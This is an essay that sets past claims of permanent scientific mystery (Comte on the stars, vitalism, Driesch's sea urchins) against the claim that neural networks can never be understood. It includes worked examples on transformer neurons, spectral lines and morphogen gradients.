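# Past Claims of Permanent Mystery and the Claim That Neural Networks Cannot Be Understood

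## What it means to say that something can never be explained

Scientists and philosophers have sometimes claimed that some part of nature would never be explained. The motto for this attitude is *ignorabimus* ("we shall not know"), which the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond used in 1872. They have made the claim about the composition of the stars, life, heredity and the chemical bond. Some now make it about large artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Enough time has passed to see whether the older claims held up. Is their record evidence for or against the claim that large networks can never be understood?

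To say that nobody has explained something *yet* is to describe the current state of research. A discovery next year would make that description out of date, but not wrong about the time it was made. An *in-principle claim* is the stronger claim that nobody will ever explain the thing. A single good explanation would refute it, but a long failure to find one cannot establish it, because we would expect a century without an explanation whether one will never come or just hasn't come yet.

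Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) contains both kinds of statement. The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein wrote there that nobody quite knows how modern networks work, and the subheading above that passage adds that "some insist interpretation is impossible". In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott judged it "likely intractable" to spell out an AI model's complete reasoning, which is a serious claim of "never", though a hedged one. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and favours more research on the problem, wrote in 2025 that for decades the conventional wisdom had been that nobody could interpret these networks.

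### Five grounds for "never"

People who make in-principle claims usually give a reason, and the reasons fall into five groups.

A *claim from access* is a claim that something can never be explained because no one can observe or measure it. The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in 1835 that astronomers would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, because they could study them only by sight.

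A *claim from irreducibility* is the claim that a whole obeys laws that do not follow from the laws of its parts. Vitalists, for instance, held that living bodies obey principles beyond those of physics and chemistry.

A *claim from computation* says that the laws are known, but that nobody could work out their consequences in a feasible time. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball makes this kind of claim about neural networks. He uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that some systems allow no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out every step.

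Someone who makes a *claim from human limits* accepts that an explanation exists but believes that human minds could not grasp it, much as a dog cannot grasp calculus. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued this about how brains give rise to consciousness.

The remaining ground for saying that something can never be explained is proof. A *proved limit* is something that a theorem shows to be impossible under stated assumptions. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, so anyone who cites one to rule out a real explanation has to show that the assumptions fit the case.

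These grounds are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, as a system in which the whole is more than the sum of its parts, and observe that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. The phrase about the whole suggests irreducibility, but the remark about molecules is a point about computation, because air molecules obey ordinary physics and there are just too many to trace. The difference matters because deriving the behaviour of the whole from the parts would refute a claim based on irreducibility, while a good approximation or a faster machine can refute one based on computation.

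### Describing, predicting, controlling, explaining

"Explain" can also refer to several achievements, so the claim that something can never be explained may be false for one and true for another. The tides show how much these achievements can differ.

Describing the tides means recording what they do. The English monk Bede wrote in 725 that the sea rises and falls 684 times in twelve lunar months, or 354 days, rather than the 708 times that two tides per solar day would give. The timing of the tides therefore follows the Moon. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) recounts how people predicted the tides long before there was a sound theory of them. A thirteenth-century table for London Bridge uses the rule that high tide comes 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian at new and full moon, and 48 minutes later each day after that. At new moon the Moon crosses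 at about noon, so the rule puts high tide at 3.48 in the afternoon, and five days later at 7.48. In the 1680s John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, used measured times of high tide on the Thames to improve on such rules and produced a table for 1683 to 1688.

Nobody could yet give a sound reason why the sea rises twice a day. Galileo attributed the tides to the Earth's own motions and dismissed any role for the Moon. His theory gave only one tide per solar day, so it predicted the tides less well than the tide tables did.

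Isaac Newton explained in 1687 that the Moon and the Sun cause the tides by pulling on the oceans through gravity, and that the tides are largest when the two line up with the Earth. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how a thing's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. It also covered less familiar patterns, such as those on coasts where one of the day's two tides is higher than the other. Mariners from north-western Europe were used to regular twice-daily tides and expected them elsewhere. James Cook met unequal tides on the Queensland coast in 1770. They puzzled him, and Woodworth counts them among the causes of the near sinking of his ship, the *Endeavour*.

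Predicting the tides still required measurement as well as theory. The tide tables that Richard and George Holden began to publish for Liverpool shortly after 1767 combined a method that Daniel Bernoulli had built on Newton's theory with four years of observations by the local dockmaster. Suppose somebody had claimed in 1600 that nobody would ever predict, explain or control high water at London. The claim about prediction would already have been wrong, the claim about explanation would have been proved wrong within the century, and the claim about control would still be right, because nobody has learned to control the tide.

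### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple operations on numbers. In a language model, the numbers represent words, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). The basic unit is the *neuron*, named by loose analogy with nerve cells. It takes in several numbers and gives out one, its *activation*. Each input to a neuron has a *weight*, a number that sets how much that input counts. Neurons form layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next.

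Nobody chooses the weights by hand; they start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Engineers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. AlexNet, a network for sorting photographs that was already well known in 2016, has more than 60 million weights. The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes.

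Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into words or pieces of words and keeps a running state for each position, a list of numbers that researchers call the *residual stream*. The layers do not replace this state; they add to it. In each layer an attention module first adds information from other positions in the text. A block of neurons known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, then adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. If h is the state before the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the two steps are:

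h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP itself works by the formula

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants (biases) that training also sets, and σ is a simple rule that acts on each neuron separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

One neuron is easy to work out by hand. Take a running state of only three numbers, 2, 1 and 3, and a neuron with the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.8 and a bias of −0.4. Multiply each number by its weight, add up, and add the bias:

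(0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (0.8 × 3) − 0.4 = 1 − 1 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 2

The result is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 2. If the 3 were a 0, the sum would be −0.4 and ReLU would change it to 0. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second set of weights and adds the results to the running state. If these weights are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, an activation of 2 contributes 0.2, −0.6 and 0.4, and the state changes from (2, 1, 3) to (2.2, 0.4, 3.4), assuming no other neuron is active and b₂ is zero. A real model does the same with thousands of neurons in each layer, at every position in the text.

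### Numbers without meanings

A reader can follow every step of that sum without learning what an activation of 2 represents. The neuron might respond to French text, to an open quotation mark, or to several unrelated things. Responding to several unrelated things could happen if the network stores more *features* (properties of the input that it represents internally) than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

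Few sciences have as much access to what they study as neural network research does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can measure a network with perfect precision, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number at any stage, like a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. To identify what is still unknown, they use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of understanding an information-processing machine: what task it performs and why, which procedure and representations it uses, and how the hardware carries the procedure out. Researchers know practically everything about a network's hardware and the multiplications that run on it, but much less about its procedure. People who studied the tides had the reverse problem, because they knew the pattern but not the forces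 that caused it.

Accurate predictions do not amount to an explanation. Bornstein's article in Nautilus describes a case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where a team trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The neural networks were right most often. A less accurate program produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma could safely go home. These patients had in fact done well in the hospital's records, but only because the hospital had always sent them to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the episode, were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, but no doctor could have read it in them.

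*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover the procedure a neural network uses. Researchers look for features and for *circuits*, sets of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. They test a proposed circuit by switching off a part, or overwriting its activation, and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, which ordinary testing had given no reason to expect. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to images and to written text. This explains the mistake and lets researchers predict how the model will treat other labels. But Barez and colleagues caution that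 even a well-tested mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over a model's behaviour.

All this assumes that a network contains something people can understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this belief as guiding the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state it as an explicit conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the procedures that let networks generalise to new cases. They argue that if the conjecture is false, mechanistic interpretability is intractable.

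Someone can deny the conjecture and still think that networks have an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation. By that standard, a full printout of a network's arithmetic might explain its output even though nobody could follow it. The physicist Mario Krenn has a similar worry about physics. He expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, though according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he also thinks that new tools could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Researchers also disagree about how tangled networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whose earlier work had helped establish the view of networks as black boxes, declared most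 neurons readable, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

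## What the stars are made of

Comte's claim about the stars is the standard example of a claim from access, and astronomers have long quoted it against him. The argument behind it is better than its reputation. Hearnshaw (2010) remarks in *Auguste Comte's Blunder* that many who ridicule the claim know little about the philosophy it came from.

### The argument of 1835

Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, started from the senses. Only sight can tell us anything about the heavenly bodies, so a blind species could have no astronomy, however intelligent it was. And an astronomer who looks at the sky can do just two things, measure angles and count elapsed time. With enough geometry and mechanics, angles and times yield the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars and planets. Finding out their chemical composition would take some other kind of investigation, so Comte concluded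 that we could never study it "by any means". His argument has three premises:

1. We can learn about the heavenly bodies only by sight.
2. Sight gives us only angles and times, and what we can calculate from them.
3. Nobody can calculate a body's chemical composition from angles and times.

Comte applied the same limit to atmospheres. Astronomers might learn that a planet had one, how far it extended and how strongly it bent light, but never its composition or even its density. He expected readers to find him too strict about temperature, because Joseph Fourier's mathematical theory of heat had already produced an estimate for the temperature of space. He still thought the true mean temperatures of the stars would stay unknown forever, because nobody could find out the state of a star's interior or how its atmosphere absorbed heat.

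The first premise was nearly true. Physicists can now also detect particles called neutrinos from the Sun, but over the next century astronomers worked out the composition of the stars from light alone. The second premise was false because sight also gives us colour, and the exact mixture of colours in a star's light depends on which substances the light has passed through.

Comte came close to seeing this. In his lesson on optics, he praised Isaac Newton for guessing that diamond would burn. Newton inferred this chemical property from an optical one, since diamond bends light strongly and the substances that bend light most are inflammable. Comte also knew that a gas's bending power depends on its chemical nature as well as its density. But bending power is a single number that many different gases could share, so astronomers could not have used it to work out what a distant atmosphere contained.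 They needed a property of light with much more detail.

### Finding sodium in sunlight

A prism spreads light into a spectrum by bending each colour by a different amount. With a narrow slit and a good prism, one can see thin dark lines across the Sun's spectrum, which otherwise looks like an unbroken rainbow. William Wollaston noticed a few of these lines in 1802. Joseph Fraunhofer, a Bavarian lens maker, drew a map with 354 of them, according to Brewster and Gladstone's *On the Lines of the Solar Spectrum* (1860). He labelled the most prominent lines with letters, giving D to a close pair in the yellow.

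The electrons in an atom can have only certain energies, for reasons that quantum theory later supplied. An atom absorbs light only when the energy of the light matches the gap between two of these levels. Each element has its own set of gaps, and therefore its own set of lines. The energy E of light with wavelength λ is

E = hc/λ

where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. If we measure energy in electronvolts (eV) and wavelength in nanometres (nm), hc is about 1240. Sodium's yellow light has a wavelength of about 589 nm, so

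E = 1240/589 ≈ 2.1 eV

A sodium atom that absorbs this light gains 2.1 eV, and one of its electrons moves up a level. When the electron drops back, the atom emits light of the same wavelength. In a flame, heat moves electrons up, and their return produces a bright yellow line. In the Sun, hot dense gas emits light of every colour, which then passes through thinner, cooler gas on its way to us. Sodium atoms in the cooler gas absorb the light at 589 nm and re-emit it in all directions, so less of it continues towards the Earth and the spectrum has a dark line at that wavelength. The line is double, at 589.0 and 589.6 nm, because the upper level is two levels very close together.

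To make the match, an observer puts salt in a flame, looks at the flame through a prism and notes the positions of the two bright lines. Sunlight viewed through the same prism shows two dark lines in the same positions. The observer concludes that the Sun's outer layers contain sodium.

A single matching line can mislead, so an identification is much safer when several lines match at once. In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra*, Kirchhoff and Bunsen (1860) reported that potassium's red line coincided exactly with the dark line A in sunlight. But line A comes from oxygen in the Earth's air. It lies near 759 nm, while potassium's red light is at about 766 and 770 nm.

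### From identifying elements to counting atoms

Fraunhofer had seen the sodium lines in both lamplight and sunlight two decades before Comte wrote. According to a lesson from SHIPS Education, he was testing glass in 1814 when he saw a pair of bright yellow lines in lamplight, and he then looked for something similar in sunlight. By 1823 he had also found the D line in the light of four stars, Capella, Betelgeuse, Procyon and Pollux, but he drew no chemical conclusion from any of these observations.

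In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff inferred that the Sun contains sodium. He and the chemist Robert Bunsen went on to record the flame spectra of many elements, and by 1861 Kirchhoff had also identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in the Sun. Comte's claim had lasted 26 years. Not everyone was persuaded immediately. *On Spectra of Electric Light*, a paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, called the explanation "singularly elegant" but objected that "much is assumed". Kirchhoff could identify sodium by its spectral lines without knowing why it has those lines, much as the makers of tide tables could predict high water without a theory of gravity.

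Stars were harder to analyze than the Sun, which sends us some ten billion times as much light as Sirius, the brightest of them. William Huggins, an amateur astronomer in London, and the chemist William Miller spent more than two years on the problem. *On the Spectra of Some of the Fixed Stars* (1864) describes how they put an alcohol lamp containing salt in front of the telescope and adjusted the instrument until the lamp's yellow lines coincided with those from an electric spark. Then they took the lamp away, pointed the telescope at a star and checked whether its spectrum had a dark double line in the same place. They could test for other elements by changing the metal that produced the spark.

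Huggins and Miller compared the spectra of sixteen elements with that of Aldebaran and found matches for nine. Five of these were correct: sodium, magnesium, hydrogen, calcium and iron. Hearnshaw judges that they misidentified the other four. Distance had made the chemistry of the stars look hopeless, but they observed that their method was "not rendered less certain by the distance of the objects". Astronomers detected helium in the Sun before chemists found it on Earth. Norman Lockyer recorded an unfamiliar yellow line in 1868, and William Ramsay found the gas responsible in a mineral in 1895.

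Huggins and Miller also noticed that Betelgeuse's spectrum had no hydrogen lines. They reasonably concluded that the hydrogen lines in other stars' spectra could not come from the Earth's air, since the air would have added them to every star's spectrum. Betelgeuse is mostly hydrogen, though the missing lines could easily have suggested that it contains little.

The reason is that hydrogen absorbs visible light only when its electron is already 10.2 eV above its lowest level. Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of 1871 gives the number of atoms in that state, n₂, relative to the number in the lowest state, n₁:

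n₂/n₁ = 4 × e^(−10.2 eV/kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvins, kT is 0.50 eV and the ratio is roughly one atom in 180 million. At 3,500 kelvins, about the temperature of Betelgeuse, it is less than one in 100 trillion. Sodium absorbs its yellow light from the lowest level, so its atoms don't have to be excited first. A trace of sodium can therefore produce a conspicuous line while a vast amount of hydrogen produces none. Working out the quantities from the darkness of the lines requires knowing the temperature and a good deal of atomic physics.

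Much of that physics dates from the 1920s. In 1920, Meghnad Saha worked out how temperature and pressure determine the share of atoms that have lost an electron. Cecilia Payne applied this theory to Harvard's collection of stellar spectra in her 1925 doctoral thesis and estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements. She found that stars with very different spectra had broadly the same composition, with hydrogen and helium far more abundant than the other elements. Payne doubted the result, and Henry Norris Russell, who reviewed the work, suggested that she describe the hydrogen figure as "almost certainly not real". Russell reached the same conclusion as Payne's analysis four years later, when he studied the Sun and estimated that it had about 20,000 hydrogen atoms for each atom of iron.

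In 1934 Albrecht Unsöld proposed that the Sun has only about 14 hydrogen atoms for each metal atom, but his model fitted the colours of sunlight badly. In 1939 Rupert Wildt suggested that hydrogen atoms with an extra electron absorb much of the Sun's light, an effect Unsöld's model had left out. Bengt Strömgren included this absorption in 1940 and calculated that hydrogen atoms outnumber metal atoms by at least a thousand to one. Full chemical analyses of other stars followed during the 1940s.

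Hearnshaw argues that astronomers identified the elements in stars quickly but took until about a century after Comte to measure their abundances. They first needed atomic theory, laboratory measurements of how strongly each spectral line absorbs, and much better instruments. In his subtitle, Hearnshaw goes further and claims that proving Comte wrong took a hundred years. That seems too generous to Comte. He had denied that anyone could study the composition of the stars at all, so Kirchhoff's short list of metals was enough to refute him.

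The claim about temperature lasted longer. Johannes Wilsing and Julius Scheiner published the first measurements in 1909, after comparing the brightness of stars with that of a standard lamp in five bands of colour. Their temperatures put the stars in roughly the right order but were well off. Ralph Fowler and Arthur Milne obtained more accurate temperatures in 1923, and the first pressures for stellar atmospheres. All of these figures describe a star's outer layers. Understanding the interior, which was Comte's main worry, required a physical theory of how stars hold together.

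### Was Comte's pessimism reasonable?

People can judge their evidence well and still be wrong. Hearnshaw calls Comte's error excusable, because the stars seemed impossibly remote (nobody had measured the distance to one before 1838) and nobody could expect to collect a sample. Comte's own argument depends little on remoteness, though. He expected astronomers to measure some of those distances soon, and he thought the composition of Venus's atmosphere was just as unknowable as that of the stars.

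Batten (2016), in *Comte, Mach, Planck, and Eddington*, defends Comte differently, pointing out that leading astronomers thought much as he did. Friedrich Bessel, who later published the first reliable distance to a star, held that the surfaces of heavenly bodies were "not the proper concern of astronomy". But Bessel was describing his profession's job, and he added that such knowledge was worth having. His view doesn't imply that the knowledge is out of reach. Some astronomers did claim that certain things would never be known. Batten notes that as late as 1906, Simon Newcomb thought humanity would never find out whether there were galaxies beyond our own.

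I would put more weight on how confusing the dark lines were in 1835. Nobody knew what caused them. Some grow darker as the Sun sinks, because they come from the Earth's atmosphere, and Brewster and Gladstone were still working out which ones in 1860. The yellow sodium line seemed to belong to no particular substance, because traces of salt get into almost everything and Fraunhofer had seen the line in burning alcohol and burning sulphur as well. Charles Babbage reported in 1830 that even seeing the lines took training.

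Still, there were clues in print. Fraunhofer had found that the lines differ from star to star. The Earth's air could not explain these differences, because all starlight passes through it. John Herschel and William Henry Fox Talbot had studied the spectra of flames. In 1834, a year before Comte's volume, David Brewster's *Observations on the Lines of the Solar Spectrum* described the dark lines that a known gas, nitrous acid gas, adds to the spectrum of sunlight passing through it. Hearnshaw thinks that Comte hadn't read Fraunhofer. Comte's lesson on optics discusses the spectrum at some length but never mentions the lines. In it, he also calls the characteristic colour of each substance "evidently inexplicable" and tells physicists to stop looking for an explanation.

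The most damaging evidence against Comte is his own rule. He wrote that we should expect to answer a question about the stars sooner or later if it clearly depends on sight, and give it up if it clearly requires something else. If we can't tell which, we should suspend judgement until we know more, and he complained that people rarely have the patience for this. He had even noticed that people who don't know mathematics cannot believe anyone could measure the distance to a planet.

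By that rule he should have suspended judgement about chemical composition. He was entitled to say that nobody in 1835 knew how to find out what a star contains. But he had no reason to think that a body's light is the same whatever the body is made of, and he needed one to claim that nobody would ever know how.

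## Vitalism: the claim that life is beyond physics and chemistry

Vitalists argued that living things obey principles of their own, which is a claim from irreducibility. Their argument differed from Comte's because he thought the stars could be studied only by sight, whereas living things could be examined directly. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, vitalism covered at least three separate claims: that only a living body can form organic substances such as urea, that only living cells can ferment sugar into alcohol, and that no physical mechanism could turn an egg into an animal.

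Immanuel Kant had made a more cautious claim in *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He called it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain "how even a mere blade of grass is produced" by natural laws with no intention behind them. He believed that people can understand an organism only by thinking of it as if someone had designed it. But he also thought it presumptuous to say that nature contains no hidden mechanism that could produce one, and he allowed that a higher understanding than ours might find it. His claim was therefore about the limits of human understanding. Natural selection, which Charles Darwin made public in 1858, counts heavily against it, because it explains how organisms could come to look designed without a designer. It does not explain how a particular seed grows into grass, and the last serious vitalists based their case on the problem of growth.

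### Making urea

In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler tried to make the salt ammonium cyanate by combining cyanic acid with ammonia. He got white crystals that did not behave like a salt. They were urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals. Wöhler wrote to his former teacher, Jöns Jakob Berzelius, that he could make urea "without need of a kidney".

Many chemistry textbooks say that this experiment killed vitalism. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, calls the story a myth and traces how it grew. What struck chemists at the time was that urea and ammonium cyanate consist of the same atoms:

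ammonium cyanate: NH₄OCN

urea: CO(NH₂)₂

Ammonium cyanate and urea each have one carbon atom, one oxygen, two nitrogens and four hydrogens, so the difference between them had to come from how the atoms are arranged. Wöhler hinted in his letter to Berzelius that making urea had implications for vitalism, but neither man announced that the vital force had been disproved. In 1837 Berzelius wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that described a vital force and did not mention Wöhler's urea.

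Defenders of the vital force could reply to Wöhler's synthesis of urea in several ways. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Wöhler pointed out that his cyanic acid and ammonia had come from organic material, so an opponent could say that something organic had survived in them. Chemists also distinguished between organic substances and organised bodies, and making a substance did not show that anyone could explain a plant or an animal. Even without these replies, the experiment could show only that urea can form without a vital force, not that no such force exists.

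The earliest printed version of the myth that Ramberg found is in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, published fifteen years after the experiment. Kopp claimed only that Wöhler had removed the boundary between organic and inorganic compounds. By 1931, a popular history by Bernard Jaffe portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who tried repeatedly to refute vitalism, although he had been trying to make something else in the experiment.

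The claim that only living things could make organic substances lost support gradually. Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from inorganic materials in 1845, and Marcelin Berthelot made many more organic compounds. After enough of these syntheses, chemists had no reason to expect that the next substance could not be made in a laboratory.

### Fermentation without yeast cells

In the 1830s three researchers independently reported that yeast is alive. The leading chemists scorned the idea. Justus Liebig and Wöhler published a satire in which tiny yeast creatures swallow sugar and excrete alcohol, as Buchner (1907) recounted in his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*. Berzelius also rejected the idea, although he believed in a vital force.

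Louis Pasteur's experiments settled that fermentation in nature requires living yeast. In *Scientific Papers*, he described fermentation as "life without air", but also as the result of a chemical process. Moritz Traube had suggested in 1858 that yeast contains a substance that breaks down sugar, much as pepsin in the stomach digests protein. Pasteur looked for such a substance and did not find one. He admitted that he was "completely in the dark" about the cause of fermentation, and he neither accepted nor rejected Traube's suggestion.

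Other scientists took Pasteur's result and came close to claiming that fermentation could not be explained even in principle. The *Award ceremony speech* by K. A. H. Mörner (1907), for Buchner's Nobel Prize, describes how they came to regard fermentation as an "expression of life" by the cells, and therefore as closed to further research. Mörner blamed Pasteur for putting "a brake on the progress of science". This is a little harsh, since Pasteur had openly admitted his ignorance.

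Repeated failures to ferment sugar without living yeast looked like evidence for vitalism. In 1846 a Berlin researcher named Lüdersdorff crushed yeast under a glass roller, which took an hour per gram, and got no gas when he added sugar. Others soaked yeast in water for weeks or boiled it in glycerine. Eduard Buchner's later work suggests why these methods failed. The active substance does not easily leave an intact cell, heat destroys it, and another enzyme from the same cells digests it within days.

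*Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (Buchner, 1897) described a faster and gentler method. Buchner mixed a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr (a powdery earth), ground the mixture to a paste, and squeezed half a litre of clear yellow juice from it in a hydraulic press. When he added cane sugar to the juice, carbon dioxide usually began to bubble out within about an hour, and in some mixtures it was still forming two weeks later. The juice also fermented glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose, which live brewer's yeast cannot ferment either.

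A few living cells might have remained in the juice, so Buchner passed it through a filter fine enough to stop them, and it still fermented sugar. It also fermented sugar when he added toluene, which stops live yeast from fermenting, and after he dried it to a solid and dissolved it again. He concluded that a dissolved protein caused the fermentation, and called it zymase. Biochemists later found that zymase is about a dozen enzymes, each of which carries out one step. Buchner had shown that sugar can ferment without living cells, contrary to the vitalists' original claim. A vitalist could still reply that only living cells make these enzymes, but that is a new claim.

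### Driesch's sea urchins

The German embryologist Hans Driesch made the most careful argument for vitalism, which he reached through an experiment that surprised him. August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux had proposed that the nucleus of an egg contains a very complicated structure that cell division splits up, so that each cell receives the parts for its own piece of the body. In 1888 Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo, as the theory predicted.

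Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins in 1891. He shook embryos at the two-cell stage until the cells separated or one of them died. At first each surviving cell divided as if its partner were still there, producing eight cells where a whole embryo would have had sixteen, and later an open hemisphere. Driesch expected half a larva, but by the next morning the hemisphere had closed into a small sphere, which went on to become a complete larva, normal except for its size. He then got the same result with single cells from the four-cell stage.

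He also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the cells divided into a flat sheet instead of the usual stacked rings. Nearly every nucleus ended up with different neighbours than usual, but the larvae still developed normally. This refuted the idea that cell division distributes the parts of a plan among the cells. Roux's frog result was also less clear than it had seemed, because the American biologist T. H. Morgan found that the surviving cell could produce a whole embryo if he turned the egg over.

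Driesch summed up his results in a formula. What a cell X becomes depends on three things:

fate of X = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the piece of embryo that contains the cell, l is the position of the cut, and E is whatever stays the same in every case and keeps the proportions right. He then asked what E could be.

### The argument that no machine could do it

By a "machine" Driesch meant any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific effect, so he was not just ruling out cogs and levers. His argument runs as follows:

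1. If physics and chemistry explain development, the embryo contains a machine whose parts have a particular arrangement in three dimensions.
2. A piece of embryo that grows into a whole animal must contain the whole machine.
3. Pieces of almost any size, from almost any place, grow into whole animals.
4. These pieces overlap in countless ways, so every bit of the embryo would have to serve as every part of the machine.
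5. No machine remains the same machine when somebody removes or rearranges its parts.

Driesch concluded that there is no machine and that E is an elementary factor of nature, not a shorthand for many interacting parts. He named it *entelechy*, a word he borrowed from Aristotle. He therefore considered biology an independent science, with laws that nobody could derive from physics and chemistry.

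This is a much better argument than saying that nobody has found the mechanism. Driesch had refuted one mechanical theory by experiment, and he then tried to show that every other one must fail for the same reason. He considered whether a substance might diffuse inwards from the two ends of a piece and so mark out the parts. He rejected the idea because he thought that mere differences in strength could hardly produce different kinds of structure, and that two independent influences would build each end at its normal size and leave nothing in between.

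### A mechanism that still works when halved

The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed in 1969 that cells acquire a value that depends on their position, as if they had coordinates, and develop according to it. He called this *positional information*. *Positional information and patterning revisited* (Wolpert, 2011) traces the idea back to Driesch's sea urchin experiments.

The simplest version uses a *morphogen*, a substance whose concentration determines what cells become. Suppose that cells at one end of an embryo hold the concentration at a fixed high value, C₀, and cells at the other end hold it at zero. The morphogen diffuses from one to the other. Once the flow has settled, the same amount passes every point, so the slope is the same everywhere and the concentration falls in a straight line. In an embryo of length L, the concentration at distance x from the source is

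c(x) = C₀(1 − x/L)

Let C₀ be 90 units, and let every cell follow the same rule: become type A above 60 units, type B between 30 and 60, and type C below 30. To find the boundaries, solve for x:

x = L(1 − c/C₀)

At 60 units, x = L(1 − 60/90) = L/3

At 30 units, x = L(1 − 30/90) = 2L/3

The embryo therefore forms three equal zones, whatever its length. If it is 300 micrometres long, the boundaries lie at 100 and 200 micrometres. If an experimenter cuts it to 150 micrometres and the two ends form again, the boundaries lie at 50 and 100. In the long embryo, the concentration 75 micrometres from the source is 67.5 units, so a cell there becomes type A. In the short one, the concentration at that distance is 45 units, so under the same rule the same cell becomes type B.

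Driesch's argument fails because it assumes that a piece must already contain the whole machine. Each of these cells contains the rule but no layout of the body, and the layout results from the rule together with the two ends. A rule that every cell carries in full is a machine that is the same in all its parts, which Driesch thought absurd, and nearly every cell in an animal does carry a full copy of its genes. In this example, Driesch's E is four numbers, the two end concentrations and two thresholds. His objections to diffusion fail too. Differences in strength can produce different kinds of structure if cells respond to thresholds, and the two ends are not independent, because the concentration at any point depends on that point's distance from both ends.

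Wolpert notes that Driesch was also mistaken to think an embryo could lose any region and still develop normally. The first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from pole to pole, so each of the first four cells keeps a share of both ends. The third division separates top from bottom. According to *Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026), the upper and lower tiers of an eight-cell embryo do not behave like smaller copies of the whole when separated.

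### Gradients in real embryos

Imagining one machine that would work is enough to refute a proof that no machine is possible. Explaining how a sea urchin develops, though, requires finding the machine it actually uses, and real embryos are more complicated than the straight-line example.

Cells can easily produce a morphogen at one end, but holding its concentration fixed at the far end is harder. Suppose that cells everywhere break the morphogen down instead. The concentration then falls roughly exponentially:

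c(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ)

The distance λ depends on how fast the morphogen spreads and breaks down, not on the length of the embryo. If the boundaries lie at 100 and 200 micrometres in a 300-micrometre embryo, they stay at about 100 and 200 in a 150-micrometre one. Type A then fills two thirds of the small embryo, type B fills the rest and type C is missing. Driesch was therefore right to worry about proportions, and something has to adjust the gradient to the size of the embryo. Timoshina and Zaraisky report that two protein-cutting enzymes, Span and Bp10, help do this in sea urchins. The levels of these enzymes change with the embryo's size, and the enzymes adjust a gradient of two other proteins, BMP and Chordin.

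Biologists have found gradients in many animals. In the fruit fly, a protein called Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end of the embryo and helps set the pattern from head to tail. The chick's wing has three digits, which embryologists number 2, 3 and 4. If an experimenter takes extra tissue from next to where digit 4 forms and grafts it onto the opposite edge of an early wing bud, the wing grows the digits 4, 3, 2, 2, 3, 4. A smaller graft gives 4, 3, 2, 2, 3, and a very small one adds only another digit 2. That tissue produces a protein called Sonic hedgehog, and changing the dose of the protein has similar effects to changing the size of the graft.

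In sea urchins, a protein called Nodal helps set up the back-to-belly axis. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* (2015) describes experiments that blocked the embryo's own Nodal and switched on the Nodal signal in two opposite cells at the four-cell stage. The larvae developed two sets of back and belly structures.

Biologists can know that gradients exist without knowing in detail how they work. Wolpert wrote in 2011 that there was no good evidence for the quantitative aspects of any of them, and that no model accounted for everything biologists had observed about Bicoid.

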